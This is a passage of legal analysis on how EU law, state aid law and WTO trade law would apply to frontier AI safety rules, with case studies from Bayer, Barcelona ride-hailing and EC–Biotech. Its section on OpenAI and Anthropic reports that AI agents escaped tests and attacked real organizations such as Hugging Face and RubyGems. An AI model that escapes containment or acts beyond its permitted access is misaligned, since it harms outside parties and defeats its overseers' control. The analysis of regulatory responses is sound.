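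In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice applied the precautionary principle to products that regulators had already approved. The Commission had restricted two Bayer neonicotinoid insecticides in 2013, after the European Food Safety Authority found high risks to bees from some uses and missing data on others. Bayer objected that the science was incomplete. The Court held that the Commission could act before completing an exhaustive assessment if studies were inconclusive but a likelihood of real harm remained.

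Both companies challenged laws that require approval before sale, and in *Bayer* the producer had to show that its product still met the conditions for approval. The AI Act does not require such approval for general-purpose models. The treaty mentions the precautionary principle only for the environment, although the courts have long extended it to health and safety. The principle would therefore apply more clearly to a model that might help someone make a pathogen than to one that might manipulate voters.

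### What proportionality adds

Even a well-supported restriction must be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose, no more burdensome than necessary, and not excessive compared with its aim. EU courts apply this test to complex technical choices much more gently than US courts apply the similar-sounding test of strict scrutiny. In *Pfizer* the judges asked only whether the ban was manifestly inappropriate, and said that public health outweighs economic interests.

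The Commission still has to assess the likely effects of a precautionary restriction. On the same day in 2018 that Bayer lost in the General Court, the chemicals company BASF won a case there over similar restrictions on fipronil, another insecticide. The court annulled most of the restrictions because the Commission had not compared the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing, which its own guidelines on precaution required. The Commission had considered the likely effects of restricting Bayer's products, and the Court of Justice later accepted that it could choose how detailed such an assessment should be.

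If the Commission wanted a model withdrawn because tests showed that it could break into hospital networks, under *Pfizer* it would not need to show that anyone had used the model to attack a hospital. Under the BASF ruling, it would be unwise to act without a written assessment of milder options, such as blocking hacking requests or limiting access to trusted customers, and of the harm to businesses that use the model. Such an assessment would be a modest burden, and it resembles what Judge Lin found missing from the Pentagon's decision on Anthropic.

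### The Commission's powers over AI models

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has four main powers, and a developer could contest each at a different point.

The Commission starts with information requests, which it has sent to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex (2026). In competition law, it can ask for information informally or order it by decision, and a company can sue over the order. The AI Act uses only the word "request" but allows a fine for ignoring one, so a developer could argue that the request is binding and can be challenged in court immediately. The developer would probably lose on the substance. The General Court upheld the document demands in Meta's competition case, and SCL's *Advocate General proposes appeal in abuse of dominance case should be dismissed* (2026) reports that the Advocate General advising the Court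 of Justice agreed.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. A developer could object that the Commission had not explained why it needed that much access. The developer might also question the quality of the tests, since the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But the act lets the Commission appoint outside experts, and *Pfizer* concerns the independence and quality of the science, not the number of staff.

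Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, says the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market, but Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The difference reflects the text of the act, which lets the Commission "request" these measures and fine a developer that refuses, but not withdraw a model itself. The Commission can require safeguards only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal does not repeat this condition, but a developer would surely argue that a more drastic measure needs at least as much evidence.

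**Fines** require proof of a breach, whereas a regulator may restrict a product as a precaution against a risk it cannot prove. To fine a developer for a poor risk assessment, the Commission must show that the assessment fell short of what the act requires and that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It need not show that the model was dangerous. The courts also have fuller powers over fines than over other decisions, and can replace the Commission's amount with a lower or higher one.

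### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The first investigations may open soon. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January, because their AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organizations. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both companies had earlier handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

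The companies' best defense is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI has said that some of the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels quoted by Soares, points out that the act is product legislation, which centers on when a product reaches the market.

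The Commission has several replies. One relies on the same article, which says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did attack real systems, but the act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape is hard to describe that way.

The Commission has also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo from the safety group Apollo Research, develops this idea more carefully, arguing that the exemption covers only work done before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. On this reading, the act applies once employees use a model in their ordinary work, unless the company built the model solely for scientific research. A hacking test would be exempt before staff had access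 to the model, but perhaps not afterward.

This reading also has weak points. The definition of putting a system into service covers a company's own use "in the Union", and a developer could argue that its engineers used the model in San Francisco. The act also applies to general-purpose models when a provider places them "on the market", a phrase that does not easily fit a model no customer can get.

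The wording of the risk duty may give the Commission a better argument. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The Commission reads the duty as applying from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. If Article 2(8) excluded everything before release, the word "development" would add very little. The companies could answer that Article 55 could still matter for a model that is already on sale and that the developer keeps training.

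The Commission would also have difficulty fining the company for the July attack on Hugging Face, because the article that allows fines took effect only on August 2. The duties already applied in July, but the Charter forbids penalties that did not exist when the offense took place. The Commission would therefore need to show a breach that continued after August 2, such as a containment policy that the company failed to correct. The same problem affects an easier charge. According to an account of the Commission's position in Soares, OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

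The uncertainty over Article 2(8) should weaken the case for a fine more than the case for an order about future conduct. A company must be able to tell in advance what conduct could lead to a penalty. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, complains that the Commission's promise to judge each case separately "is not enough for legal certainty". The Commission could make a fine easier to defend by publishing its interpretation now and fining only later conduct. It could also concentrate on how the companies assessed risks from models already on sale, where the exemption does not apply.

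### One fine, from investigation to judgment

A hypothetical developer has €20 billion in annual turnover, so its maximum fine is €600 million. One of its models escapes from a test in late 2026 and attacks a company in Germany. The Commission eventually fines the developer €200 million, of which €120 million is for failing to assess the risk of escape and €80 million is for reporting the incident too late. The dates below assume that the investigation takes as long as X's, the General Court takes about as long as it did with Amazon, and an appeal lasts a little over two years.

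| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The Commission opens an investigation |
| Early 2028 | It sends its preliminary findings, and the developer replies |
| January 16, 2029 | The developer receives the decision |
| March 26, 2029 | Last day to sue |
| April 2029 | The developer pays or provides a bank guarantee |
| July 2031 | The General Court gives judgment |
| September 2031 | Last day to appeal |
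| Late 2033 | The Court of Justice gives judgment |

The developer would have almost no chance of getting the fine suspended, because it can borrow an amount equal to 1% of its turnover. If it wins, the Commission must also repay any money it has collected, with interest. Courts excuse a company from providing a bank guarantee only in exceptional cases, usually when the guarantee would endanger the company's existence.

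In court, the developer argues that Article 2(8) exempted the test, that the Commission misjudged the state of the art in containment, and that the fine is disproportionate. Judges decide the first point for themselves because it is a question of law. On the second, they check that the Commission's facts are accurate and complete and support its conclusion. If they find that the test was exempt research but that the duty to report still applied because the developer sold an earlier version of the same model, they could annul the €120 million and keep the €80 million.

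Either side could appeal on points of law. The schedule may even be too short. In March 2019 the Commission fined Google about €1.5 billion over its AdSense advertising contracts, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2024. In November 2026 an Advocate General concluded that the General Court had required too much of the Commission (Schrepel 2026, *The dog that did not bark*), and the appeal was still open more than seven years after the fine.

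An order to withdraw the model would be more urgent for the developer than the fine. The developer would also have a stronger claim of irreparable harm, because it could show that customers were leaving for rivals and might never return. However, the Amazon order suggests that a credible safety risk would outweigh that harm. The developer could also ask for the expedited procedure, under which ByteDance got its judgment in eight months. By then it would probably have a newer model to sell, and might prefer to offer the Commission binding commitments on that model instead.

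## Barcelona's ride-hailing limits and the use of state aid law

ByteDance, Amazon and X challenged EU laws or the Commission's decisions under them. A company that objects to a national or city government's rule can instead argue that the rule gives its competitors illegal state aid under EU law, or that it restricts the company's freedom under EU law to set up business in another member state. Ride-hailing firms made both arguments against Barcelona, and only the second succeeded.

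### What state aid law forbids

Article 107(1) TFEU stops member states from favoring particular firms in ways that distort competition in the EU. A measure is state aid only if it meets four conditions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prestige and Limousine* (2023) lists:

- The state provides the help, using state resources.
- The help is a selective advantage, meaning that comparable firms do not get it.
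- It distorts competition, or threatens to.
- It could affect trade between member states.

The last two conditions are usually easy to meet. Even help for a purely local firm can affect trade, because it makes the local market harder for foreign firms to enter. Most disputes are therefore about state resources and selectivity. Both cover more than cash subsidies, since a tax break or cheap public services also spare a firm costs it would normally bear.

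The ban has many exceptions. A government can ask the Commission to approve planned aid, and the Commission often does so for aims such as research or environmental protection. Member states granted €168.23 billion of aid in 2024, or 0.94% of their combined GDP, according to the European Commission's *What the EU does*. If a government grants aid without approval, the Commission can order it to recover the money with interest.

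State aid cases involving large technology companies have mostly concerned aid the companies received. The Commission decided that two Irish tax rulings endorsing how Apple allocated profits within its group were illegal aid. The General Court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice restored it on September 10, 2024, more than ten years after the formal investigation began in June 2014. Steptoe's *Ireland gains €13 billion from Apple loss* says Apple had to give up about €13 billion in tax breaks, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Commission v. Ireland and Others (C-465/20 P)* (2024) puts the total recovery at €14.3 billion. Ireland received the money even though it had fought the case on Apple's side.

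A company can also use state aid law to challenge a regulation, by arguing that the regulation is aid to its rivals. The main obstacle is that most regulations cost the state nothing.

### When a rule costs the state nothing

A German law of 1990 made electricity suppliers buy renewable power produced in their area at minimum prices. For wind and solar power, the minimum was 90% of the average price that consumers paid. The law's extra costs to Schleswag, a supplier in northern Germany, rose from 5.8 million marks in 1991 to an estimated 111.5 million in 1998. The law passed part of these costs on to PreussenElektra, which ran the larger network that supplied Schleswag. PreussenElektra sued to get some of its money back.

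In *PreussenElektra AG v Schleswag AG* (2001), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the law gave wind farms an "undeniable advantage", but held that this was not state aid because private electricity suppliers paid for it. The suppliers' lower profits might have reduced the tax they paid, but the Court treated that as an inherent effect of such a law. It also rejected the Commission's argument that the ban on state aid should cover any support that a state orders private firms to finance.

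Later rulings counted private money as state resources if it passed through a fund under constant public control, according to White & Case's *A more restrictive approach to State resources*. The Court returned to a narrower view in 2019, in a case about Germany's newer renewable energy scheme.

A 2011 ruling on Dutch emissions trading, reproduced by Lexploria, shows how a regulation can count as state aid. The Netherlands limited nitrogen oxide emissions from about 250 large industrial plants. Plants could sell the difference if they emitted less than their standard allowed, or buy allowances to avoid a fine if they emitted too much. The Commission had approved the scheme but classified it as aid, and the Dutch government objected to the classification.

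The Court agreed with the Commission. The government had created valuable allowances and given them away when it could have sold or auctioned them, and had given up possible income from fines. The scheme was also selective, because smaller polluters had to limit their emissions too but only plants with a thermal capacity above 20 megawatts could trade. The government argued that this threshold served the environment, but the Court held that a measure with a good purpose still counts as aid, though the purpose can help to get it approved.

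### Minicabs and London's bus lanes

London lets its black cabs drive in most bus lanes at busy times but bans minicabs, which customers must book in advance. Eventech, a subsidiary of the minicab company Addison Lee, challenged more than £180,000 in fines for using the lanes. The city's transport authority, TfL, said that admitting tens of thousands of minicabs would make buses less reliable for 6.5 million passengers a day. The New Law Journal reports that in 2012 the High Court in London rejected all of Eventech's EU law arguments, including those on freedom of establishment and state aid. An appeals court then asked the EU's Court of Justice about state aid.

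Eventech argued that London gave black cabs free use of valuable public property and excused them from fines. In January 2015 the Court of Justice rejected both points. London did not run its bus lanes as a business, so it was not giving up a charge it would otherwise have collected. Black cabs owed no fines because they were allowed in the lanes, according to Landmark Chambers' *Court of Justice considers whether black cab only bus lanes are a State aid*. By contrast, in the Dutch case, plants could pay to avoid a fine for emitting too much.

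The Court also thought that the two kinds of taxi were probably not comparable. Only black cabs may pick up passengers who hail them in the street. They must be wheelchair accessible and charge regulated fares, and their drivers must have passed a difficult exam about London's streets.

Parret and van Heezik (2018), in *Eventech, the Selectivity of a Bus Lines Policy*, think that the Court did not examine the policy closely enough. Black cabs and minicabs compete directly for customers who book ahead, and London might have kept its buses moving with less harm to that competition. They also report the criticism that the Court stretched state aid law by suggesting that a preferential right could be aid even if the state pays no money. That suggestion did not help Eventech, but it might encourage other companies to try the argument.

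### Barcelona's cap

Spain once allowed only one private-hire license for every 30 taxi licenses. It dropped the limit in 2009, and the number of ride-hailing cars in Barcelona grew quickly until 2015. In 2018 the metropolitan authority brought back the ratio for the city and its suburbs. The area had 10,523 taxi licenses, so the ratio allowed about 350 private-hire cars. The authority also required a local license on top of the national one.

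Prestige and Limousine, part of the ride-hailing group Cabify, was one of 15 companies that asked a Catalan court to annul the regulation. The court suspected the authority mainly wanted to protect the taxi industry, and asked the Court of Justice whether the rules broke EU law.

The Court rejected the state aid argument in only a few paragraphs. Taxi companies gained from having fewer competitors, but the authority neither paid them nor relieved them of any cost. The cap also did not reduce public revenue or create a real risk of doing so. Because the cap involved no state resources, it was not state aid, even if it was unfair to Cabify.

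Article 49 of the same treaty protects **freedom of establishment**, the right of people and companies from one member state to set up in another. It applies regardless of who pays, and covers any national measure that prohibits this, impedes it or makes it less attractive. A government can justify such a measure only if it serves an overriding public interest and is proportionate. Prestige and Limousine was challenging a Spanish rule in a Spanish court, but the Court could still answer because the rule also applied to companies from other member states.

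Barcelona's first reason for the cap was that ride-hailing threatened the economic survival of taxis, which the city valued as a regulated service open to everyone. The Court held that keeping taxis profitable is a "purely economic" aim and can never justify a restriction on establishment. Spanish law classed taxis as a "service of general interest", but this did not change the outcome because the authority had not given taxi companies a precise enough public service task. The Court accepted that regulating taxis can protect quality and safety, but limiting their competitors did not in itself serve those goals.

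The city could rely on its other aims, traffic management and environmental protection, but it had little evidence that the cap served them. The ride-hailing companies and the Commission said that ride-hailing reduces private car use and that the regulation already required the cars to have their own parking. Neither Barcelona nor the Spanish government refuted this. At the hearing, Spain said it knew of no study of how ride-hailing affected the city's traffic or environment, or of what the cap would achieve. The Court also named milder options, such as emission limits and restrictions at certain times or in certain areas. It concluded that EU law forbids the cap unless the Catalan court finds that the cap suits these aims and goes no further than necessary.

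The Court was more favorable to the local license, allowing Barcelona to require one if the criteria are objective and known in advance and the procedure does not repeat checks already made for the national license. Taxi drivers also welcomed part of the ruling, because the city could still restrict ride-hailing under certain conditions (Catalan News' *European Courts overturn limits on ride-hailing services such as Uber and Cabify* (2023)).

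### Could an exemption for small AI developers be state aid?

Rules for frontier AI often treat large developers more strictly than small ones. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they carry systemic risk. A large developer might argue that this lighter treatment is state aid to its rivals.

The state aid argument fails against the AI Act itself because aid must be attributable to a member state, and the EU legislature wrote the Act's exemptions. The Court of Justice repeated this requirement in a recent case about German power plants, as described in Lexxion's *The State Can Confer an Advantage without Committing State Resources*. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, lost on this point in 2006. It had complained that Germany's tax exemption for aviation fuel was aid to airlines, but an EU directive required the exemption.

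The argument would have more chance against a measure that a member state designed itself. These examples are hypothetical:

| National measure | What the state gives up | Likely to be aid? |
|---|---|---|
| Small or open-source developers need no safety audit | Nothing | No |
| Large developers must share safety tools with small ones for free | Nothing | No |
| Small developers pay no supervision fee | The fee | Possibly |
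| Large developers pay into a public fund that supports small ones | Money under public control | Probably |
| One domestic developer gets free time on a state supercomputer | The value of the computing | Probably |

If a safety audit costs €2 million a year, a small developer that is exempt saves that amount, but the treasury loses nothing, so *PreussenElektra* and the Barcelona ruling both suggest that the exemption is not state aid. The developer also avoids fines for having no audit, but only because it doesn't need one, just as black cabs avoid fines for using bus lanes because they are allowed to use them.

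A fee waiver is riskier for the government. If the annual fee were €200,000, each exempt company would save €600,000 over three years, twice the amount that EU rules generally treat as too small to count as state aid. The government would argue that small developers are not comparable to large ones because their models pose less risk. A complainant could cite the Dutch case, in which a size threshold did not save the scheme. A threshold based on what a model can do would be easier to defend than one based on revenue, since a small company can also release a dangerous model.

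Subsidized computing is the easiest kind of support to challenge as state aid. A paper published by the OECD describes EU support for computing through initiatives such as AI Factories, which give AI companies access to public supercomputers. If a member state gave one developer free access, it would be supplying a service on preferential terms, which is a familiar kind of aid. The government could still ask the Commission to approve it, for example as support for research. The ban on state aid generally does not cover money that the EU's own institutions control.

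### Winning without escaping the rule

If a complaint succeeded, the rival would have to repay the value of its free computing with interest, or pay the fee that had been waived. The complainant would still have to publish its safety plan, report incidents and pay its own fee.

In another 2006 case, the industrial gas company Air Liquide objected to paying Belgian local taxes on motors when some other firms were exempt. The Court of Justice held that a company cannot avoid a tax by showing that someone else's exemption is state aid, unless the tax itself finances the aid. A large AI developer might therefore escape payments into a fund that supports its competitors, but this would not release it from any safety duty.

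A state aid complaint could widen a safety rule, because a government that can no longer exempt some developers may have to apply the rule to all of them. But if small domestic firms could not afford to comply, the government might prefer to weaken the rule for everyone. This seems the most plausible way for state aid law to harm a safety rule, and whether it happened would depend more on politics than on the ruling.

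The Commission can also be slow to decide state aid complaints. Albos-Energy, a Bulgarian company, sued the Commission in October 2025 for failing to decide its 2024 complaint on time, according to MLex's *Albos-Energy sues EU Commission over state aid complaint at EU court* (2025).

No AI developer appears to have made a state aid complaint about a safety rule or a rival's access to public computing, although such complaints are not always public. AI companies have complained to the Commission about Meta, which shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp and later offered them access for a fee. Quartz (2026) reports that complaints from three companies led to the Commission's investigation. But that is an antitrust case about Meta's own conduct and does not involve government aid.

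### A national license for frontier models

A developer challenging a national safety rule would do better to use Cabify's other argument, that the rule breaches Article 49, because a court that agrees must set the rule aside. An American developer could normally bring this claim through a subsidiary in the EU. If the subsidiary served the country from another EU country, it would rely on the freedom to provide services instead.

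If a member state required its own license before anyone could release a frontier model there, a developer would first argue that the AI Act already regulates these models and leaves little room for national rules. If that failed, it would argue that the license restricts freedom of establishment and duplicates the act's checks. It would have a very strong case if ministers had said they wanted to give domestic AI companies time to catch up, because that is an economic aim, like protecting taxi income.

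The state would be in a much better position if it aimed to prevent cyberattacks or the misuse of biology. Under the Barcelona ruling, approval in advance is necessary only when a later check would come too late. The state could readily meet this condition for open models, because a developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The condition is harder to meet for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off. The state would also need supporting evidence, such as test results and a written comparison with milder options, whereas Barcelona's file contained none.

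## The biotech dispute at the WTO: does trade law permit precaution?

In *Pfizer*, the court let EU regulators act on uncertain science, but it interpreted only EU law. Foreign governments can also challenge a European safety rule at the WTO under trade treaties, and the closest precedent for a new technology is *EC–Biotech*. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought that case in May 2003 over Europe's treatment of genetically modified (GM) crops. They won in September 2006, mainly because of how Europe had delayed and justified its decisions, not because the panel thought caution was wrong.

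### Europe's pause on GM crops

EU law required companies to get approval before they sold a GM crop. Approvals stopped in the late 1990s as several member states held out for stricter rules on labeling and tracing GM products. In *European Communities*, Howse and Horn separate the WTO complaint into three parts: the general pause in approvals, the delays to particular products, and bans by individual member states on products the EU had already approved.

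The panel judged all three under the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers protection against pests, diseases and unsafe food. The agreement requires governments to complete approval procedures without "undue delay" and to base safety measures on science.

The EU denied that it had paused approvals, but the panel found a pause from June 1999 to August 2003 and undue delays for 24 of the 27 products at issue, according to the US Trade Representative's record of the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. A regulator may take the time it reasonably needs to check a product. But the panel did not accept that Europe could put off every final decision because its laws needed improvement or the science was still developing. A cautious regulator could have rejected an application or attached conditions to an approval.

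The complainants also argued that the pause had no scientific basis. They lost on that point because the panel treated the pause as a decision about procedure rather than about how much safety to require.

Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed nine national bans on biotech products such as corn and oilseed rape, according to Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*. The bans needed a scientific basis, and the panel held that none rested on a proper risk assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had reviewed the evidence these countries submitted and still considered the products acceptable.

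### When evidence is insufficient

Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement allows governments to adopt provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. A government that does so must rely on whatever relevant information it has, look for more, and review the measure within a reasonable time. Europe argued that Article 5.7 protected the national bans.

The panel disagreed. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed database on environmental treaties, the record did not show that there was too little evidence to assess the risks. The EU had already carried out risk assessments of these products. On this reading, a government can use Article 5.7 when scientists cannot yet assess a risk, but not merely because some people remain worried after an assessment.

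Howse and Horn think the panel could have been more sensitive to scientific disagreement, since some of the countries had closely re-examined the EU's assessments. They accept that deference was difficult in this case, because Europe's trade lawyers had to question the judgment of Europe's own regulators.

The EU did not appeal. In 2008, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body took a more flexible approach. It held that new research can make evidence insufficient even if it once seemed adequate, and that a government may rely on a respectable minority of scientists. Howse and Horn expect that ruling to reduce the importance of *EC–Biotech*.

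### What the panel did not decide

FoodNavigator's *WTO GM food ruling ignores safety question* (2006) quotes a WTO statement that the panel did not examine whether GM food was safe. The panel also did not examine whether Europe could require approval before sale, or whether Europe's product-by-product assessments complied with WTO law, according to a summary of the interim report in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *From 800 pages to 1* (2006).

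The panel also avoided deciding whether precaution is a general principle of international law. Its report, *European Communities* (WTO, 2006), says that the legal debate was still going on and that the case did not require an answer. But it quotes a 1998 Appellate Body ruling that "responsible, representative governments commonly act from perspectives of prudence and precaution" when a risk could cause irreversible harm. Under that ruling, panels must bear this in mind when they judge whether a government has enough evidence, but precaution does not override the treaty's text.

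### What the winners got

The EU had resumed approvals before it lost the case. Its new labeling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004, and the Commission approved a GM sweet corn in May. The panel therefore told the EU to correct the general pause only if it had not already ended.

Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, then agreed to suspend the process a month later. The Trade Representative's office still lists the case as pending.

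In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use or economic effects, and more than half of them did so. This fits the panel's reasoning that if a measure also serves aims outside the SPS Agreement, a government may be able to defend that part of it under other WTO treaties, which do not require a scientific basis. Howse and Horn consider this reasoning a step forward. The complainants got faster decisions on their applications, but much of Europe still does not grow the crops.

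### Which treaties cover AI

The SPS Agreement would not cover a rule on frontier models. It applies to risks from pests, diseases, and additives, contaminants or toxins in food. A model could help someone design a pathogen, but the model itself is not a pest or a contaminated product. A government restricting such a model would therefore not have to meet the requirement that the national bans on GM crops failed to meet.

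The **Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT)** covers mandatory rules on product characteristics. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, argues that the EU's AI Act meets this definition because it sets binding requirements for AI products according to their risk. However, the TBT Agreement applies only to goods, so it fits a robot with built-in AI much better than a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. A duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident also concerns what the developer does, not a characteristic of its product.

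If the TBT Agreement did apply, a rule could be no "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective", such as national security or human health. A panel would have to consider the risks of not meeting that objective. This would help a government defend a precautionary rule, because a small chance of a very large disaster can still be a large risk. The complainant would normally have to show that a less restrictive measure would protect people just as well.

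Governments must also use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF, accuses the EU of ignoring international AI standards in order to write its own. That objection would be hard to make against tests for catastrophic risk, because the methods are immature and few agreed standards exist.

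The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) more naturally fits a model that customers use over the internet. Each government lists the service sectors it promises to open. In those sectors, it generally may not limit the number of foreign suppliers or treat them worse than domestic ones. The EU and the United States both made broad promises on computer services in the 1990s, long before today's chatbots, so a complainant would have to show that using a model falls within one of the computer service categories they listed.

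Both treaties have rules against delay similar to the one Europe broke in *EC–Biotech*. The TBT Agreement requires governments to complete product checks as quickly as possible, and GATS requires them to decide on license applications within a reasonable period. If a country required approval for frontier models but left foreign applications unanswered until it had written better rules, it could lose a dispute for much the same reason Europe did. A refusal with reasons, or a temporary approval with conditions, would be easier to defend.

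### Antigua's victory over the United States

*US–Gambling* shows how GATS applies to an online service. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, had built an internet gambling industry that served American customers. In 2003 it complained that three US federal laws kept its companies out. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, the United States replied that it had never promised to open its gambling market, and it expected to win easily.

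The US list of promises included "other recreational services (except sporting)", which the Appellate Body read as covering gambling. It then treated a complete ban on remote gambling as limiting the number of suppliers to zero. Under this reasoning, a ban on all foreign chatbots could breach a market access promise. A rule that admits any model that passes a safety test would not, because it sets a quality standard rather than limiting the number of suppliers.

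The United States also relied on the exception for measures necessary to protect public morals. The panel accepted that the laws served this purpose but held that they were not necessary, because the United States had refused to discuss alternatives with Antigua (Our World Is Not for Sale). The Appellate Body reversed the finding on necessity in 2005, reasoning that talks with an uncertain outcome were not a real alternative to a ban. But the United States still lost because another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to foreign and domestic companies.

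A government restricting a frontier model would more likely rely on the neighboring exceptions for life and health or for public order. The public order exception requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society, so test results would matter. Because of the horse-racing point, a country that blocked a foreign model for its ability to break into computer networks but left an equally capable domestic model on sale would have difficulty using any of these exceptions.

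Antigua gained very little from winning. Instead of opening its market, the United States began withdrawing its promise on gambling in 2007 and offered other trading partners better access to different service sectors in return. Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by about $3.4 billion a year. In December 2007 an arbitrator allowed $21 million, because he assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only horse-race betting.

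Raising tariffs on American goods could have hurt Antigua's own consumers, so the arbitrator let Antigua suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. Antigua does not appear to have done so. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* still lists the dispute as pending.

### National security at the WTO

A government might also argue that an AI restriction protects its national security. The WTO's treaties on goods and services let a country take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". For decades governments disagreed about whether a panel could review such a claim.

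Ukraine brought the first case to settle whether a WTO panel has the power to examine a security measure. From 2016 Russia stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan from crossing the Ukrainian-Russian border, and it later extended the restrictions to goods bound for Kyrgyzstan. Russia said the panel had no such power. The United States took a similar view, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception*.

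In April 2019 the panel in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* held that it could review Russia's security claim, and found that Russia had met the test (Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019)). The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it described as armed conflict or a situation of serious tension or instability. Russia's relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly qualified. The panel left Russia to define its own security interests in good faith, and asked only whether the measures could plausibly protect them.

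The security exception would suit a restriction on models from a hostile country during a crisis. It suits an ordinary safety law poorly, because the fear that a model might cause a catastrophe is not an emergency between states. In 2022 WTO panels rejected a US attempt to defend steel and aluminum tariffs under this exception, because a worldwide glut of steel was not serious enough to count as such an emergency.

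Foreign governments would also have had difficulty challenging the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models under GATS, because GATS mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell a service, and the order kept foreign customers from using an American one.

### Treaty bans on demanding source code

Some newer trade agreements contain a more specific limit on AI oversight. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, bars member countries from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member country as a condition for selling or using the software. The ban also covers an "algorithm expressed in that source code".

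Under an exception in the article, regulators and courts may require a company to make code available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if they protect the code from unauthorized disclosure. The word "specific" suggests that a regulator needs a particular reason to see the code and cannot routinely collect it from every developer.

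| Requirement for a foreign developer | Likely position under Article 19.16 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or test results | Allowed, because nobody sees the code |
| Let officials test the model by sending it prompts | Allowed, for the same reason |
| Show a regulator the code after an incident | Allowed under the exception |
| Give a regulator the code before every release | Doubtful, unless each review counts as a specific inspection |
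| Show a private auditor the code before release | Doubtful, because the exception mentions only regulators and courts |

The Illinois audit should be safe because the auditor reviews documents and does not necessarily need the code. It is less clear how the article applies to model weights, because they are numbers produced by training, not instructions a programmer wrote, and the treaty defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps. The wording favors the regulator, though Canada could argue on behalf of a Canadian developer that the weights and the program that runs them are inseparable.

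The USMCA also contains general exceptions based on those in GATS, and a security exception broader than the WTO's, with no list of qualifying emergencies. A country that required developers to hand over code before release could rely on these exceptions if it had evidence of a serious danger. The article would therefore restrict some forms of inspection but probably not stop a well-designed safety regime.

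The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand source code when it evaluates a general-purpose model. The USMCA's ban on such demands does not bind the EU, but the EU's trade agreement with Britain has a similar ban, with an exception for regulators who protect the safety of online users. That exception would help the Commission if Britain objected.

The United States once promoted these clauses worldwide. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for one in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce, and for proposals to protect cross-border data flows. The Biden administration wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. The United States did not endorse the text negotiators published in 2024, which has no source code clause. The withdrawal did not change the USMCA.

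The second Trump administration has returned to the older position, at least in agreements with individual countries. Its October 2025 trade agreement with Malaysia bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. The provision protects American developers abroad without placing a new limit on inspections in the United States.

### China's complaint about the AI Act

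The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) in November 2021, and China formally raised a trade concern about it in March 2022. Governments use these "specific trade concerns" to question one another in front of the whole committee, often before a rule becomes law, without starting a lawsuit.

China first made eight points, including requests that the EU narrow the definition of AI and remove national authorities' power to see the source code of high-risk systems. The EU answered that authorities needed the code to check whether such systems complied, and would have to give reasons for requesting it. China later questioned the act's penalties and its procedures for checking products.

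The complaint seems to have had little effect. Lachmann finds in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (2025) that the EU explained its draft but showed little interest in changing it. The final definition of AI remained broad. Lachmann thinks the EU was unwilling to compromise because the act was central to its image as a regulator that defends European values.

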